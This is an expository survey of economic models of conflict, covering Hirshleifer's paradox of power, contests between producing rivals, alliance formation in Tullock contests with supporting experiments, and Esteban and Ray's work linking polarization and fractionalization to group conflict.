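Suppose one side has 150 and the other has 50. If each could keep what it produced, their incomes would be 150 and 50. Instead, both spend 50 on fighting. The richer side produces 100, the poorer side produces nothing, and each ends up with 50. Output falls from 200 to 100, and the richer side bears the whole loss.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this effect its name. Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In the example, moving one unit from production to fighting takes one unit out of the common pool, whichever side does it. When the two efforts are equal, it also wins either side the same extra share of the pool. The two sides therefore choose the same effort, which uses a third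 of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's.

Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up with equal incomes, from a weak form, in which incomes are unequal, but less so than the original resources. The weak form applies when the poorer side has less than a quarter of the total resources, which is too little to fight as hard as it would like.

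| Resources | Fighting effort | Joint output | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 43 and 20 | 137 | 94 and 43 |

In the last row, the poorer side has more than twice what it could have produced in peace. With r = 1, a side gains from fighting whenever it starts with less than a quarter of the combined resources. Such a side would have no reason to accept secure property rights unless the richer side paid it to.

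Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor. But he noted that if fighting is decisive enough, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one. With r = 4 and resources of 150 and 50, the richer side puts about 69 into fighting and the poorer side puts in all 50. Their incomes are 63.5 and 17.3, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in initial resources. With these resources, the paradox fails when r is above about 3.4.

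The strong form also depends on output being a simple sum. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, restates Hirshleifer's more general formula. Writing q₁ and q₂ for the resources that the two sides put into production, it is

Y = A(q₁^(1/s) + q₂^(1/s))^s

A measures overall productivity. The number s measures how much each side's production makes the other's more valuable, and might rise as two countries trade more. With s = 1, the formula is again a simple sum. With s = 2, r = 1 and resources of 150 and 50, the richer side puts about 53 into fighting and the poorer side about 34. The poorer side now keeps 16 for production, because the first few units it puts into production add a lot to the total. The richer side's income is about 1.6 times the poorer side's.

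When r = 1 in this model, two equal sides spend half their resources on fighting for any value of s. More trade doesn't reduce that share, because a higher s raises both the value of the prize and the output lost to fighting.

### Testing the paradox

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments in which 279 subjects divided their resources between production and fighting. The results supported the paradox of power. In their handbook chapter *The Paradox of Power*, they repeat that highly decisive conflicts are an exception.

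This is useful evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model, especially since subjects often do badly in ordinary Tullock contests. It doesn't show whether the incentives in real conflicts are similar. The experimenters decided that output went into a common pool, whereas few countries put their whole national income at stake.

### When one side is worse at production

Two sides can also have equal resources but differ in how productive they are. Suppose each has 100, but a unit of resources put into production yields only a quarter as much for side 2 as for side 1. Side 2 then gives up little output by fighting. With r = 1, side 2 puts 83.3 into fighting and side 1 puts in 41.7. Joint output is 62.5, and side 2 gets two-thirds of it.

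The less productive side ends up with 41.7, compared with 25 in peace, and the more productive side ends up with 20.8, compared with 100. Caruso describes a 1992 model by Skaperdas with a similar result, in which the side whose work adds less to joint output is more powerful. In one equilibrium, that side arms and the other only produces. Since nobody fights back, this might look like cooperation, which Skaperdas points out is consistent with one side dominating the other.

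An equilibrium like that requires a success function that gives an unarmed side some share of the pool, such as the difference form. Complete peace is then possible too. When the two sides' efforts are nearly equal, the first unit of effort gains a side an extra k/4 of the pool but loses it half a unit of output, because it would have received only half of what that unit produced. Both sides therefore stay unarmed if their combined resources are no more than 2/k, which is 50 when k = 0.04.

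Two equal sides with combined resources of more than 50 put all of the excess into fighting. If they have 200, each puts 75 into fighting and has an income of 25, the same as if they had started with 50 between them and never fought. Caruso reports that Neary (1997), using the same kind of success function, also found peace when total wealth was very low. In these models, poor societies are peaceful because there is too little to take, contrary to the common idea that scarcity causes conflict.

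Neary called the fully armed outcome Hobbesian, and called it banditry when the poorer side puts everything into fighting, as in the example with 150 and 50. Banditry does not arise under some standard production formulas, perhaps because even a very poor side then has something worth producing, as in the example with s = 2.

### Defences and rulers

The common pool is the least realistic part of Hirshleifer's model. A farmer in it can't keep a single sack of his own grain without fighting for it. Caruso describes a 1995 model by Grossman and Kim in which each side starts with its own property and first decides how much to spend on defending it. If a side has defences h and its rival has weapons z, it keeps a fraction

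1/(1 + θz/h)

of its property, where θ measures how effective weapons are against defences. When h and z are equal, a side keeps half if θ is 1 and 80 per cent if θ is 0.25.

A side may build enough defences to deter its rival from attacking. Defences still cost something, but Caruso reports that the total cost is lower in such an equilibrium than in any where property is less than fully secure. How secure property is depends on θ and on how much an attack destroys, not on how rich the two sides are. A relatively poor side may still prefer less security if weapons are effective and attacks don't destroy too much.

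Grossman had earlier objected that the rival sides in Hirshleifer's approach were all like rulers, with no subjects. In his 1991 model, a ruler taxes peasants and hires some of them as soldiers, while the peasants divide their time between farming, soldiering and rebellion. High taxes discourage farming and make a successful rebellion more likely. Even a ruler who faces no rebels may therefore have to keep taxes down and pay for an army.

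### Order without a ruler

Hirshleifer's 1991 model covers a single division of output. But groups without a common ruler often fight over land, and land won this year helps feed next year's army. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer concludes that this kind of anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

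An example shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose two sides always spend the same fraction of their land's output on fighting, and one of them happens to get 60 per cent of the land. It can then put 1.5 times as much effort into fighting as its rival. The table shows its share of the land in later rounds.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
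| r = 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The advantage fades when r is below 1 and grows when r is above 1. With r = 0.5, the land returns to an even split. With r = 2, each victory gives the winner the resources for a bigger one, and one side soon has nearly everything.

The two sides can also choose what fraction of their land's yield to spend on fighting. Call these fractions f₁ and f₂, and suppose each side looks ahead to the division of land that will eventually result. The division stops changing when

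p₁/p₂ = (f₁p₁/f₂p₂)ʳ, and so p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(r/(1 − r))

The exponent rises from 1 when r = 0.5 to 9 when r = 0.9 because extra land supports extra fighting, which wins more land. Side 1 chooses f₁ to maximize (1 − f₁)p₁. If the two sides are equal, each devotes a fraction r/(2 − r) of its resources to fighting, which is a third when r = 0.5, 60 per cent when r = 0.75 and 82 per cent when r = 0.9.

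If each side's land yields 100, each side lives on 67 when r = 0.5 but only 18 when r = 0.9. If the minimum income needed to survive is 30, anarchy would break down at r = 0.9 even though the division of land was stable. New rivals can also push income below the minimum. With r = 0.5, four sides sharing the same land would have about 29 each.

### Is more wasted than in a contest for a fixed prize?

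Neary (1997), in *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict*, finds that rivals tend to spend relatively more on redistributing wealth when they also produce it. In the example with resources of 150 and 50, the two sides spend 100 fighting over an output of 100. They would spend only 50 in a Tullock contest for a fixed prize of 100 with r = 1.

The two sides put more into fighting in the production model than in a lobbying contest because each side's rival bears part of the lost output. A lobbyist who spends one more dollar loses the whole dollar. In the production model, a side that moves one more unit into fighting would have had to share the output from that unit, so between equal rivals it loses only half a unit.

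But the comparison depends on what we count as the prize. If we count the combined resources of 200, the waste is one half, the same as in a Tullock contest for 200. For other values of r, two equal sides spend a fraction r/(1 + r) of their resources on fighting, whereas Tullock's formula gives r/2 of the prize. By this measure, there is more waste in the production model when r is below 1 and less when r is above 1. The production model's formula also holds for r above 2, where Tullock's doesn't, because a side can't lose more than it has and would get nothing if it didn't fight, so dropping out is never attractive.

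*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares what happens in the two kinds of model as more people join. In the following table, r is 1, each person in the production model brings resources of 100, and the fixed prize is 200 however many people compete for it.

| People | Production: each fights with | Production: each ends with | Fixed prize: each spends | Fixed prize: each gains |
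|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 2 |

A newcomer to the fixed-prize contest competes for the prize without adding to it, so the others' gains shrink quickly. In the production model, the newcomer also brings resources, so incomes fall more slowly. Joint output is still 100 in every row, because extra fighting uses up everything the extra people could have added.

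Hausken also lets people fight on two levels, within their own group and against another group. By his formulas, with r = 1 on both levels and two groups of ten, each person in the production model spends 47 per cent of their resources on fighting colleagues and 50 per cent on fighting the other group, leaving less than 3 per cent for production. This is partly because each person would receive only a twentieth of whatever they produced.

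When the prize is fixed, people spend 180 times as much on fighting members of their own group as on fighting the other group. Each member relies on the others to win the prize for the group, then fights them for a share of it. Hausken considers such a low level of fighting between groups unrealistic.

The choice of model can therefore reverse practical advice. Müller and Wärneryd argued that a firm whose members compete over a fixed rent wastes less if it has an outside owner, because a common opponent leaves the members less to fight over among themselves. Hausken finds that in the production model, an outside owner who produces nothing always adds to the waste. Choosing between the two recommendations requires knowing how much of the firm's income depends on its members' work.

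### Repeated contests

de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each of whom meets four neighbours every round. Two cooperators earn 1 each when they meet. A defector who meets a cooperator earns a larger amount, b, and the cooperator earns nothing. Fighters force whomever they meet into a Tullock contest, in which both players stake part of their accumulated wealth and the winner takes the loser's stake. Everyone loses a tenth of their wealth at the end of each round, and players tend to copy richer neighbours.

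Only cooperators sustain this economy. Defectors need cooperators to exploit, and fighters only transfer wealth. If the cooperators die out, everyone's wealth shrinks towards zero, a state de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call a "dead economy".

In the model, fighters can protect cooperation. With r = 0.45, fighters die out if players stake less than about 40 per cent of their wealth on contests. Above that level, fighters and cooperators can survive together while defectors disappear, even at values of b where defectors would otherwise invade. When players stake 70 per cent, this continues until b is about 1.8. Staking even more eventually hurts the fighters, because their losses grow along with their winnings.

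Fighters disappear when r is above about 0.6. Cooperators are richer on average, so a more decisive contest favours them. Hirshleifer's anarchy also lasts only when decisiveness is low, although there each side both produces and fights. The models also differ in what follows a breakdown. In the example of the two sides fighting over land with r = 2, one side ends up with nearly everything. On the grid, high decisiveness removes the fighters and leaves full cooperation if b is low, or a dead economy if b is high enough.

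The simulated players also have much less choice than those in Hirshleifer's model. They copy a neighbour's way of life, and everyone stakes the same fixed fraction of their wealth, so nobody weighs another hour of farming against another hour of fighting. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which ways of life spread than about how much a calculating rival would devote to fighting.

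## Three rivals and the choice to form an alliance

The groups in Hausken's models had fixed members, but rivals can also choose whether to form an alliance. In the standard Tullock contest, two of three equal rivals gain nothing by allying against the third and can easily end up worse off.

### Two against one

Suppose three equal rivals compete for a prize of 1, with r = 1. If each fights alone, each spends 2/9, so together they spend two-thirds of the prize. Each wins a third of the time and has a payoff of 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9.

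Now let two of them form an alliance. They add their efforts together, and if they win, they split the prize equally without a fight. Write a for the allies' combined effort and c for the outsider's, so that the alliance wins with probability a/(a + c). Each ally still chooses and pays for its own effort, but gets only half the prize when the alliance wins. The conditions for the best efforts are

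each ally: ½ × c/(a + c)² = 1

outsider: a/(a + c)² = 1

Both hold only if c = 2a, which gives a = 1/9 and c = 2/9. The alliance wins one time in three, although its members would together have won two times in three if they had fought separately. If they contribute equally, each has a payoff of 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9, the same as when it fought alone. The outsider spends the same as before but wins twice as often, and its payoff rises from 1/9 to 4/9.

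*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) points out that these conditions determine only the allies' combined effort, not how they divide it. One ally could provide all the effort and have an expected payoff of 1/18, while the other provides none and has an expected payoff of 1/6.

An alliance may also break up after winning. If the two allies then fight a Tullock contest against each other for the whole prize, each spends 1/4 and has a payoff of 1/4. Winning the first contest is therefore worth only 1/4 to each of them, and the ally's condition becomes

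¼ × c/(a + c)² = 1

The outsider's condition is unchanged, so c = 4a, which gives a = 0.04 and c = 0.16. The alliance wins one time in five, and each ally's payoff is 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.03. The first contest uses up 0.2 of the prize. The second uses up 0.5 but happens only if the alliance wins, so average total spending is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| | All fight alone | Two ally and share | Two ally, then fight |
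|---|---|---|---|
| Each ally's payoff | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Outsider's payoff | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Outsider's chance of winning | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| Total spending | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Both alliances cut the waste by at least half, but all of the benefit goes to the rival they were formed to defeat. In the last column, the outsider gains about 0.53 and the allies together lose about 0.16, so the outsider could compensate them for allying against it and still be better off.

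In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders use the term "alliance formation puzzle" for the fact that alliances are common in war, politics and business, although even a small cost of setting one up would make it a bad idea.

### Free riding and the fight over the spoils

The allies do so badly because each free-rides on the other's effort and expects to lose some of the spoils in a later fight. We can separate these two causes by supposing that the allies could agree on their efforts and keep to the agreement. An alliance that shared peacefully would then behave like a single rival with a prize of 1. It would spend 1/4, win half the time and leave each member with 0.125. The table gives each ally's payoff in all four cases.

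| | Share peacefully | Fight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Allies agree on their efforts | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| Each ally chooses alone | 0.111 | 0.030 |

The later fight between the allies causes nearly all the harm here. Free riding hurts the allies a little if they will share the prize. It helps them slightly if they will fight over it, because the outsider spends only 0.16 when they free ride, compared with 0.22 when they don't.

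Esteban and Sákovics (2002) studied temporary alliances of this kind in *Olson vs. Coase*. The title refers to two views of groups. Economists who follow Ronald Coase expect members to bargain their way to an efficient plan, so a group never does worse than its members would separately. Mancur Olson thought free riding made groups less effective as they grew.

Esteban and Sákovics assume that the cost of effort rises with its square, so two people sharing a task bear a lower total cost than one person doing it all. Even so, each of two equal allies gets a payoff of 0.151, compared with 0.222 without the alliance. By their formulas, the alliance raises the outsider's payoff from 0.222 to about 0.41. When they varied the three players' strengths, an alliance sometimes benefited one partner but never both. The outsider always gained, and in about half of the cases it gained more than the allies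 lost.

They also considered allies with similar aims, such as two parties on the same side of politics, who would each be fairly content to see the other win. An alliance still made both worse off, unless they agreed completely, in which case it made no difference.

Esteban and Sákovics had two examples in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together while knowing that their own interests were opposed, and the coalitions that win revolutions have almost always broken up. Both examples fit the model's account of what happens after a victory. But the model predicts that these alliances would not form in the first place, so it must be missing something.

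### Stronger together

Two rivals may gain from an alliance if their combined effort counts for more than their separate efforts. Skaperdas explored this in 1998 with three rivals whose efforts were fixed. Suppose each has an effort of 1, and the success function raises an alliance's combined effort to the power r. Two allies then beat the third player with probability 2ʳ/(2ʳ + 1), and each gets the prize in half of their wins. Each ally's chance is better than the 1/3 it had alone if 2ʳ is more than 2, which requires r to be above 1. With r = 2, for example, each ally's chance is 40 per cent. Garfinkel describes the same condition in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*.

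Esteban and Sákovics object that this result depends on treating efforts as fixed. When allies can choose how much effort to make, free riding may eliminate the advantage of size.

Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, let players choose their efforts but make allies' efforts complementary, so that each ally's contribution makes the other's more useful. If two allies each contribute e, their alliance has a strength of

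2^(1/(1 − σ)) × e

where σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 0, this is just the sum, 2e. With σ = 0.5 it is 4e, and with σ = 0.75 it is 16e.

Allies who will fight each other over the prize need a large bonus from combining their efforts. By Konishi and Pan's formulas, two of three equal rivals gain from such an alliance only if σ is above about 0.7, which means their combined effort must count for more than five times its sum. If they can share the prize peacefully, any bonus is enough.

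Allies may also lower each other's costs. Boudreau and Sanders give the example of the Syrian civil war, where American aircraft made ground fighting less costly and troops on the ground found targets for the aircraft. In their model, if an alliance cuts its members' costs by 20 per cent and they split the prize equally, each gets 0.133 instead of 0.111. The allies still free-ride and win only 38 per cent of the time.

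Budget limits are another possible explanation. Konishi and Pan cite work by Konrad and Kovenock on contests that the highest spender always wins. In these contests, two players with tight budgets can benefit from allying against a third.

### Alliances on both sides

With three players, only one alliance can form, and the player left out gets the benefit. This changes when there are enough players for two alliances.

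Suppose four equal rivals form two pairs, and the members of the winning pair then fight each other for the prize. Winning is worth 1/4 to each member, so each pair spends only 1/16, or 1/32 per member. Each player's payoff is 1/8 − 1/32 = 0.094, compared with 0.0625 if all four fight alone. Free riding now benefits everyone, because it makes both pairs spend less.

Garfinkel uses this effect to explain alliances. In her model, the prize is a resource such as land, which the winning alliance farms together. The members divide their labour between production and guarding their shares, much as the two sides do in Hirshleifer's model. In an alliance of two, each member ends up with a quarter of what the land could produce, the same as in the fight over the spoils. Joint production therefore gives the allies no advantage in itself, and they gain because the contest between alliances is milder.

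Smaller alliances are better for everyone in this model, as long as nobody is left alone. By Garfinkel's formulas, if twelve people form two groups of six, each person gets 1.8 times as much as they would alone. If they form six pairs, each person gets 3.5 times as much.

It is less clear that such alliances would last. If one of the four rivals left their partner, the remaining pair would face two single players who each valued winning at 1. The pair would give up, and the player who left would get 0.25. But the members of that pair would then get nothing, so they would have reason to split up too, which would return all four to 0.0625. Garfinkel assumes that people look ahead to this final outcome before they leave, and finds that at least one arrangement with real alliances is stable if there are enough people.

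In Konishi and Pan's model, players lack this kind of foresight. They can move to any alliance they like, and each takes the others' choices as given. With weak complementarity, players leave their alliances to fight alone. With strong complementarity, everyone joins one alliance, which has no rival, so its members fight only each other. Only moderate complementarity produces two rival alliances of similar size, and everyone is then better off than without them. In the example with four players, two pairs stay together when σ is in a narrow range, between about 0.69 and 0.79. At the bottom of that range, a pair's effort already counts for about four and a half times the sum of its members' efforts.

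### How allies divide the prize

Allies could discourage free riding by dividing the prize in proportion to effort. Suppose ally 1 spends x₁, ally 2 spends x₂ and the outsider spends c. Ally 1's expected winnings are the alliance's chance of winning multiplied by ally 1's share:

(x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₂ + c) × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + c)

This is what ally 1 would expect to win by competing alone. The rule removes free riding but brings back the original contest, with payoffs of 1/9 and two-thirds of the prize wasted.

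Boudreau and Sanders therefore combine proportional sharing with lower costs. If costs fall by 20 per cent, each ally gets 0.148, compared with 0.133 from an equal split. The outsider's payoff falls to 0.053, so the alliance now hurts it. But the three players use up about 65 per cent of the prize, compared with about 35 per cent when the allies split it equally.

When there are two alliances, each has a reason to choose the harsher rule. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) surveys work that began with Shmuel Nitzan's 1991 model of sharing rules, and reports that two groups of equal size both choose to reward effort, although both would be better off sharing equally. The table shows why, using two pairs that compete for a prize of 1. Each entry gives the payoff to each member of pair A, then to each member of pair B.

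| | Pair B shares equally | Pair B rewards effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair A shares equally** | 0.19, 0.19 | 0, 0.25 |
| **Pair A rewards effort** | 0.25, 0 | 0.06, 0.06 |

If only one pair rewards effort, its members spend so much competing for shares that the other pair gives up. Each pair does better by rewarding effort, whatever the other does. They end up with 0.06 each, the same as if they had never formed alliances.

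Boudreau and Sanders think sharing rules help explain military spending in NATO. The studies they cite found that larger economies in the alliance spent a larger share of their income on defence between 1960 and 1966, which suggests that smaller members were free riding. NATO then relied on American nuclear weapons, which protected every member whatever it spent. From 1967, NATO planned to meet a limited attack with conventional forces, so each country's safety depended more on its own army. Studies covering 1967 to 1992 found no significant link between the size of a member's economy and the share of income it spent on defence. The link returned in the 2000s and was significant in every year from 2011 to 2017.

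The timing fits their argument, but much else happened over those decades, including the end of the Cold War. Also, NATO members receive protection rather than shares of a captured prize, so the evidence is more relevant to free riding than to any way of dividing a prize.

### Which alliances last

All three rivals could avoid the contest by forming one alliance and splitting the prize peacefully. Each would get 1/3, three times as much as from fighting alone. Whether this peace lasts depends on what the other two would do if one player left. The player who left would get 4/9 if the others stayed together, and so would have a reason to leave, but only 1/9 if they split up.

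In *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, Sánchez-Pagés (2007) finds the same pattern with more players. When the rest of a group stays together after a member leaves, the only stable outcome is for everyone to fight alone. When a member's departure breaks up the group, larger alliances and even universal peace can be stable, unless members lose too much in fighting over the spoils.

He also allows for a partial peace within the winning alliance. Its a members share a fraction μ of the prize equally and fight over the rest, so that winning is worth

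(V/a) × (μ(a − 1) + 1)/a

to each. This runs from V/a when they share everything to V/a² when they fight over everything. If two of three rivals agree to share half the prize peacefully, each has a payoff of about 0.065. That is better than 0.03 but still well below the 0.111 that each would get alone.

Peace can also fail when sharing is easy. Sánchez-Pagés considers players who decide one after another and can't change their minds once an alliance has formed. If the first player chooses to fight alone, the others may still find it worthwhile to ally. In the three-player example, they would be indifferent between allying and fighting separately, and if they allied, the first player would get 4/9 instead of the 1/3 it would get under peace.

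Bloch calculates which alliances are stable among ten players when everyone outside the alliance fights alone. He assumes that an alliance breaks up completely if one member leaves, so it is stable if each member does at least as well as in a ten-way fight. This depends on how much the alliance's victory is worth to each member, compared with winning alone. His thresholds, converted into percentages of the full prize, are as follows.

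| Members of the alliance | Minimum value of winning to each member |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 7 | 68% |
| 8 | 52% |
| 9 | 11% |

Two allies who split a sum of money get 50 per cent each, but they would each need 90 per cent. An alliance that splits the prize equally and leaves out two or more rivals will spend nothing and win nothing, because its members care too little about winning. Only an alliance of nine can split the prize equally and break even. Smaller alliances need a prize that members can enjoy together, such as a law that suits them all or a border that protects them all.

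The stable sizes can have gaps between them. Suppose that each time an alliance doubles in size, the value of winning to each member falls by about 9 per cent. Alliances of two and of six to nine are then stable, but alliances of three to five are not. A pair loses little by sharing, and a large alliance has few rivals left outside it, but a middle-sized one has neither advantage.

All of these models assume that a fight will happen. Countries often form alliances to prevent one, but an alliance can't do this in a Tullock contest with r = 1, because peace is never an equilibrium. Bloch describes models by political scientists in which a country signs a treaty to show that it is willing to fight, or to make it embarrassing to abandon its ally. Either may deter an attacker. One study of past wars found that defensive alliances reduced the risk of war and offensive ones raised it. An early count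 suggested that allies kept their promises only 27 per cent of the time, but a later one, which took account of what each treaty required, put the figure at about 75 per cent.

### Alliances in the laboratory

Herbst and colleagues tested the three-player contest on 231 people in Munich. The prize was 450 tokens, and allies who won split it equally. In some rounds, the computer decided whether players A and B would be allies. In others, A and B voted, and if they disagreed, the computer chose at random. The table shows average efforts after the first five rounds.

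| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone, chosen by the computer | 100 | 136.0 |
| Ally, chosen by the computer | 25 | 51.9 |
| Ally, after a vote | 25 | 62.9 |

Allies spent much less than people who fought alone, but over twice as much as predicted. The alliances won about 48 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 33 per cent.

In theory, A and B should be indifferent between allying and fighting alone, so a small fee for either option should have decided every vote. When fighting alone cost each of them 5 tokens, 63 per cent of votes were for an alliance. When an alliance cost them 5 tokens, 49 per cent of votes were still for one.

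Many of these people were probably right to want an ally. If all three players each spend 136 tokens, each can expect to gain only about 14, whereas members of the alliances chosen by the computer earned an average of 46.8. An alliance reduces what people lose by overbidding. The puzzle is based on the assumption that people fighting alone would choose the equilibrium effort, but these people spent more.

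The players who spent most when fighting alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues compare them to William Tell, who says in Schiller's play that a strong man is strongest alone. Players who spend heavily have good reason to avoid an alliance, because their partner can free-ride on them. A player's vote was therefore a clue to how much they would spend, and allies seem to have responded to it. Players who voted for an alliance spent 59.4 tokens if their partner had also voted for one, but 49.6 if their partner had voted against it. The partners who had voted against it spent 87.4 tokens.

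Voting may also have made allies more loyal. After allowing for differences between players, allies who had both voted for the alliance each spent slightly more (about 5 tokens) than allies chosen by the computer. But the outsider also appears to have spent more against alliances formed by a vote. These alliances won no more often than the others and earned less, at 40.4 tokens per member.

Allies in this experiment never had to fight each other. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, studied alliances that could break up after a victory, and found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Players expected this and put less effort into defeating the common enemy, as the theory predicts.

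In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), the same three economists studied what makes allies fight each other. Allies were more likely to fight over the spoils when a peaceful division would have given one of them more than the other. They could also declare in advance that they would not attack each other, but these declarations were not binding and did not make a peaceful settlement more likely. In the three-player example, a binding promise would raise each ally's payoff from 0.03 to 0.11.

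## Ethnic groups and the intensity of conflict between them

The rivals so far have mostly been individuals or small alliances. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray extended the contest to whole populations, in which everyone contributes effort towards the outcome their group prefers. They asked whether a country with two large groups should expect more conflict than a country with ten small ones, and found that the answer depends on what the groups are fighting over.

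### A contest between populations

Esteban and Ray (1999), in *Conflict and Distribution*, suppose that each group wants a different outcome, such as making its own language the official one. All members of the winning group benefit equally, regardless of its size. A group's chance of winning is its share of total effort, as in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Each further unit of effort reduces a person's welfare by more than the one before. The members of each group jointly choose the effort that is best for all of them.

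In the examples below, an effort of x costs a person x²/2, and winning is worth 1 more to each member than losing. If two groups make up fractions n₁ and n₂ of the population, average effort per person is √(n₁n₂), which is 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.4 for an 80 per cent majority facing a 20 per cent minority. Each person makes the same effort in either group. The majority can shift the odds more by raising each member's effort, but it faces a weaker opponent, and with only two groups these effects cancel out.

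With three groups, the relationship between group sizes and conflict is less simple.

| Group sizes | Average effort |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.471 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.468 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.470 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.500 |

As the third group shrinks, conflict first falls slightly and then rises to its highest level. Esteban and Ray prove that an even split between the two groups furthest apart produces the most conflict possible, provided any two groups mind each other's victory equally.

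Without that condition, three groups can fight harder than two. In one of their examples, each of three equal groups loses 16 if one rival wins but only 1 if the other does, and in every pair only one group faces the larger loss. Average effort is about 1.37. If only two of the groups competed, it would be at most 1, because one of them would lose little if the other won.

Distance between groups also affects who fights hardest. Suppose a political spectrum has two equally large radical groups at opposite ends and a moderate group in the middle, and that radicals dislike a win by the other extreme twice as much as a win by the moderates. If each radical group has 40 per cent of the population, it contributes about 45 per cent of the effort. If each has only 10 per cent, it contributes about 8 per cent. A radical group's share of the effort exceeds its share of the population only when each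 radical group has more than 25 per cent of the population, so public conflict can make a society look either more or less extreme than it is.

### Two measures of division

Researchers often measure ethnic division by fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups:

F = sum over all groups of nᵢ(1 − nᵢ)

In 1994 Esteban and Ray had proposed another measure, polarization. In the form used here, it is

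P = sum over all i and j of nᵢ²·nⱼ·dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, meaning how much a member of group i loses if j gets its way instead of i. Squaring nᵢ gives extra weight to large groups, on the idea that people identify more strongly with a group when it has more members. (Allmis later borrowed the word polarization for a model of ideological factions, where it means dispute intensity.)

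For m groups of equal size, each at distance 1 from the others, these formulas become F = 1 − 1/m and P = (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Going from two groups to ten raises fractionalization from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers polarization from 0.25 to 0.09.

### Public and private prizes

Esteban and Ray (2011) show in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* that both measures matter, but for different prizes. A public prize, such as political power, religious dominance or status, is worth the same to each winner however many there are, while a private prize, such as land or oil money, has to be divided among them.

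The case of m equal groups shows where the two measures come from. Let w be what winning is worth to each member and ρ be average effort per person. If everyone in one group spends one more unit, the group's chance of winning rises at the rate (1/m)(1 − 1/m)/ρ. The extra unit costs each member ρ, because the cost of effort x is x²/2 and everyone is spending ρ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

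ρ² = w × (1/m)(1 − 1/m)

If the prize is public and worth 1 to each winner, the right-hand side is P. If the prize is instead a pot of money worth 1 for each person in the country, each winner gets m, because the winning group is a fraction 1/m of the population. The right-hand side then becomes 1 − 1/m, which is F.

| | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0.25 | 0.09 |
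| Fractionalization | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average effort, public prize | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average effort, private prize | 0.71 | 0.95 |

When the prize is private, groups of all sizes compete for the same amount, so the contest resembles Tullock's lottery, in which N players together spend a fraction (N − 1)/N of the prize. The expression for F is the same. When the prize is public, a small group has less to gain in total because fewer people benefit if it wins. Dividing the population into smaller groups therefore reduces how much effort is worthwhile for each group.

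Many conflicts are about both kinds of prize. If a fraction λ of the prize is public, then in a large population

ρ² ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

where α measures group cohesion. A different cost of effort changes the left-hand side but not the right. By this formula, two equal groups fight harder than ten only if more than about 71 per cent of the prize is public.

The formula is exact for equal groups at equal distances, but otherwise it is usually an approximation because it ignores differences in effort between groups. Suppose a majority of 80 per cent and a minority of 20 per cent fight over a private prize with α = 1. Each member of the minority has four times as much to gain as a member of the majority and puts in twice as much effort, so the minority wins one time in three. The true value of ρ² is 0.40, while the formula gives 0.32. Still, Esteban and Ray simulated many societies with five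 groups and found that the formula ranked them well. Its correlation with the true value was above 0.96 in every set of simulations they report except one, where it was 0.88.

### Cohesion

In this model, cohesion means how far members act for the group's benefit, and α is the weight that people give to each fellow member's payoff compared with their own. (Allmis uses "cohesion" in a different sense.) Cohesion could reflect real concern for the group, or leaders who keep members in line with promises and threats.

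Without cohesion, the free riding that weakens small alliances would nearly end conflict between large groups. If two equal groups in a country of a million people fight over a private prize, average effort is 0.71 when cohesion (α) is 1, 0.22 when it is 0.1, and only 0.001 when it is zero. In a large population, cohesion raises the effects of polarization and fractionalization in the same proportion, so it changes the amount of conflict but not which of two divided countries has more.

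The model assumes the groups are already in conflict, so it doesn't explain why fighting starts. People who expect a very costly fight may have more reason to avoid it.

### Testing the theory on 138 countries

Earlier studies had mixed results. In 2003 James Fearon and David Laitin found little evidence that ethnic diversity was a major direct cause of civil violence. In 2005 José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol instead linked civil conflict to polarization, using a measure that treated all groups as equally far apart.

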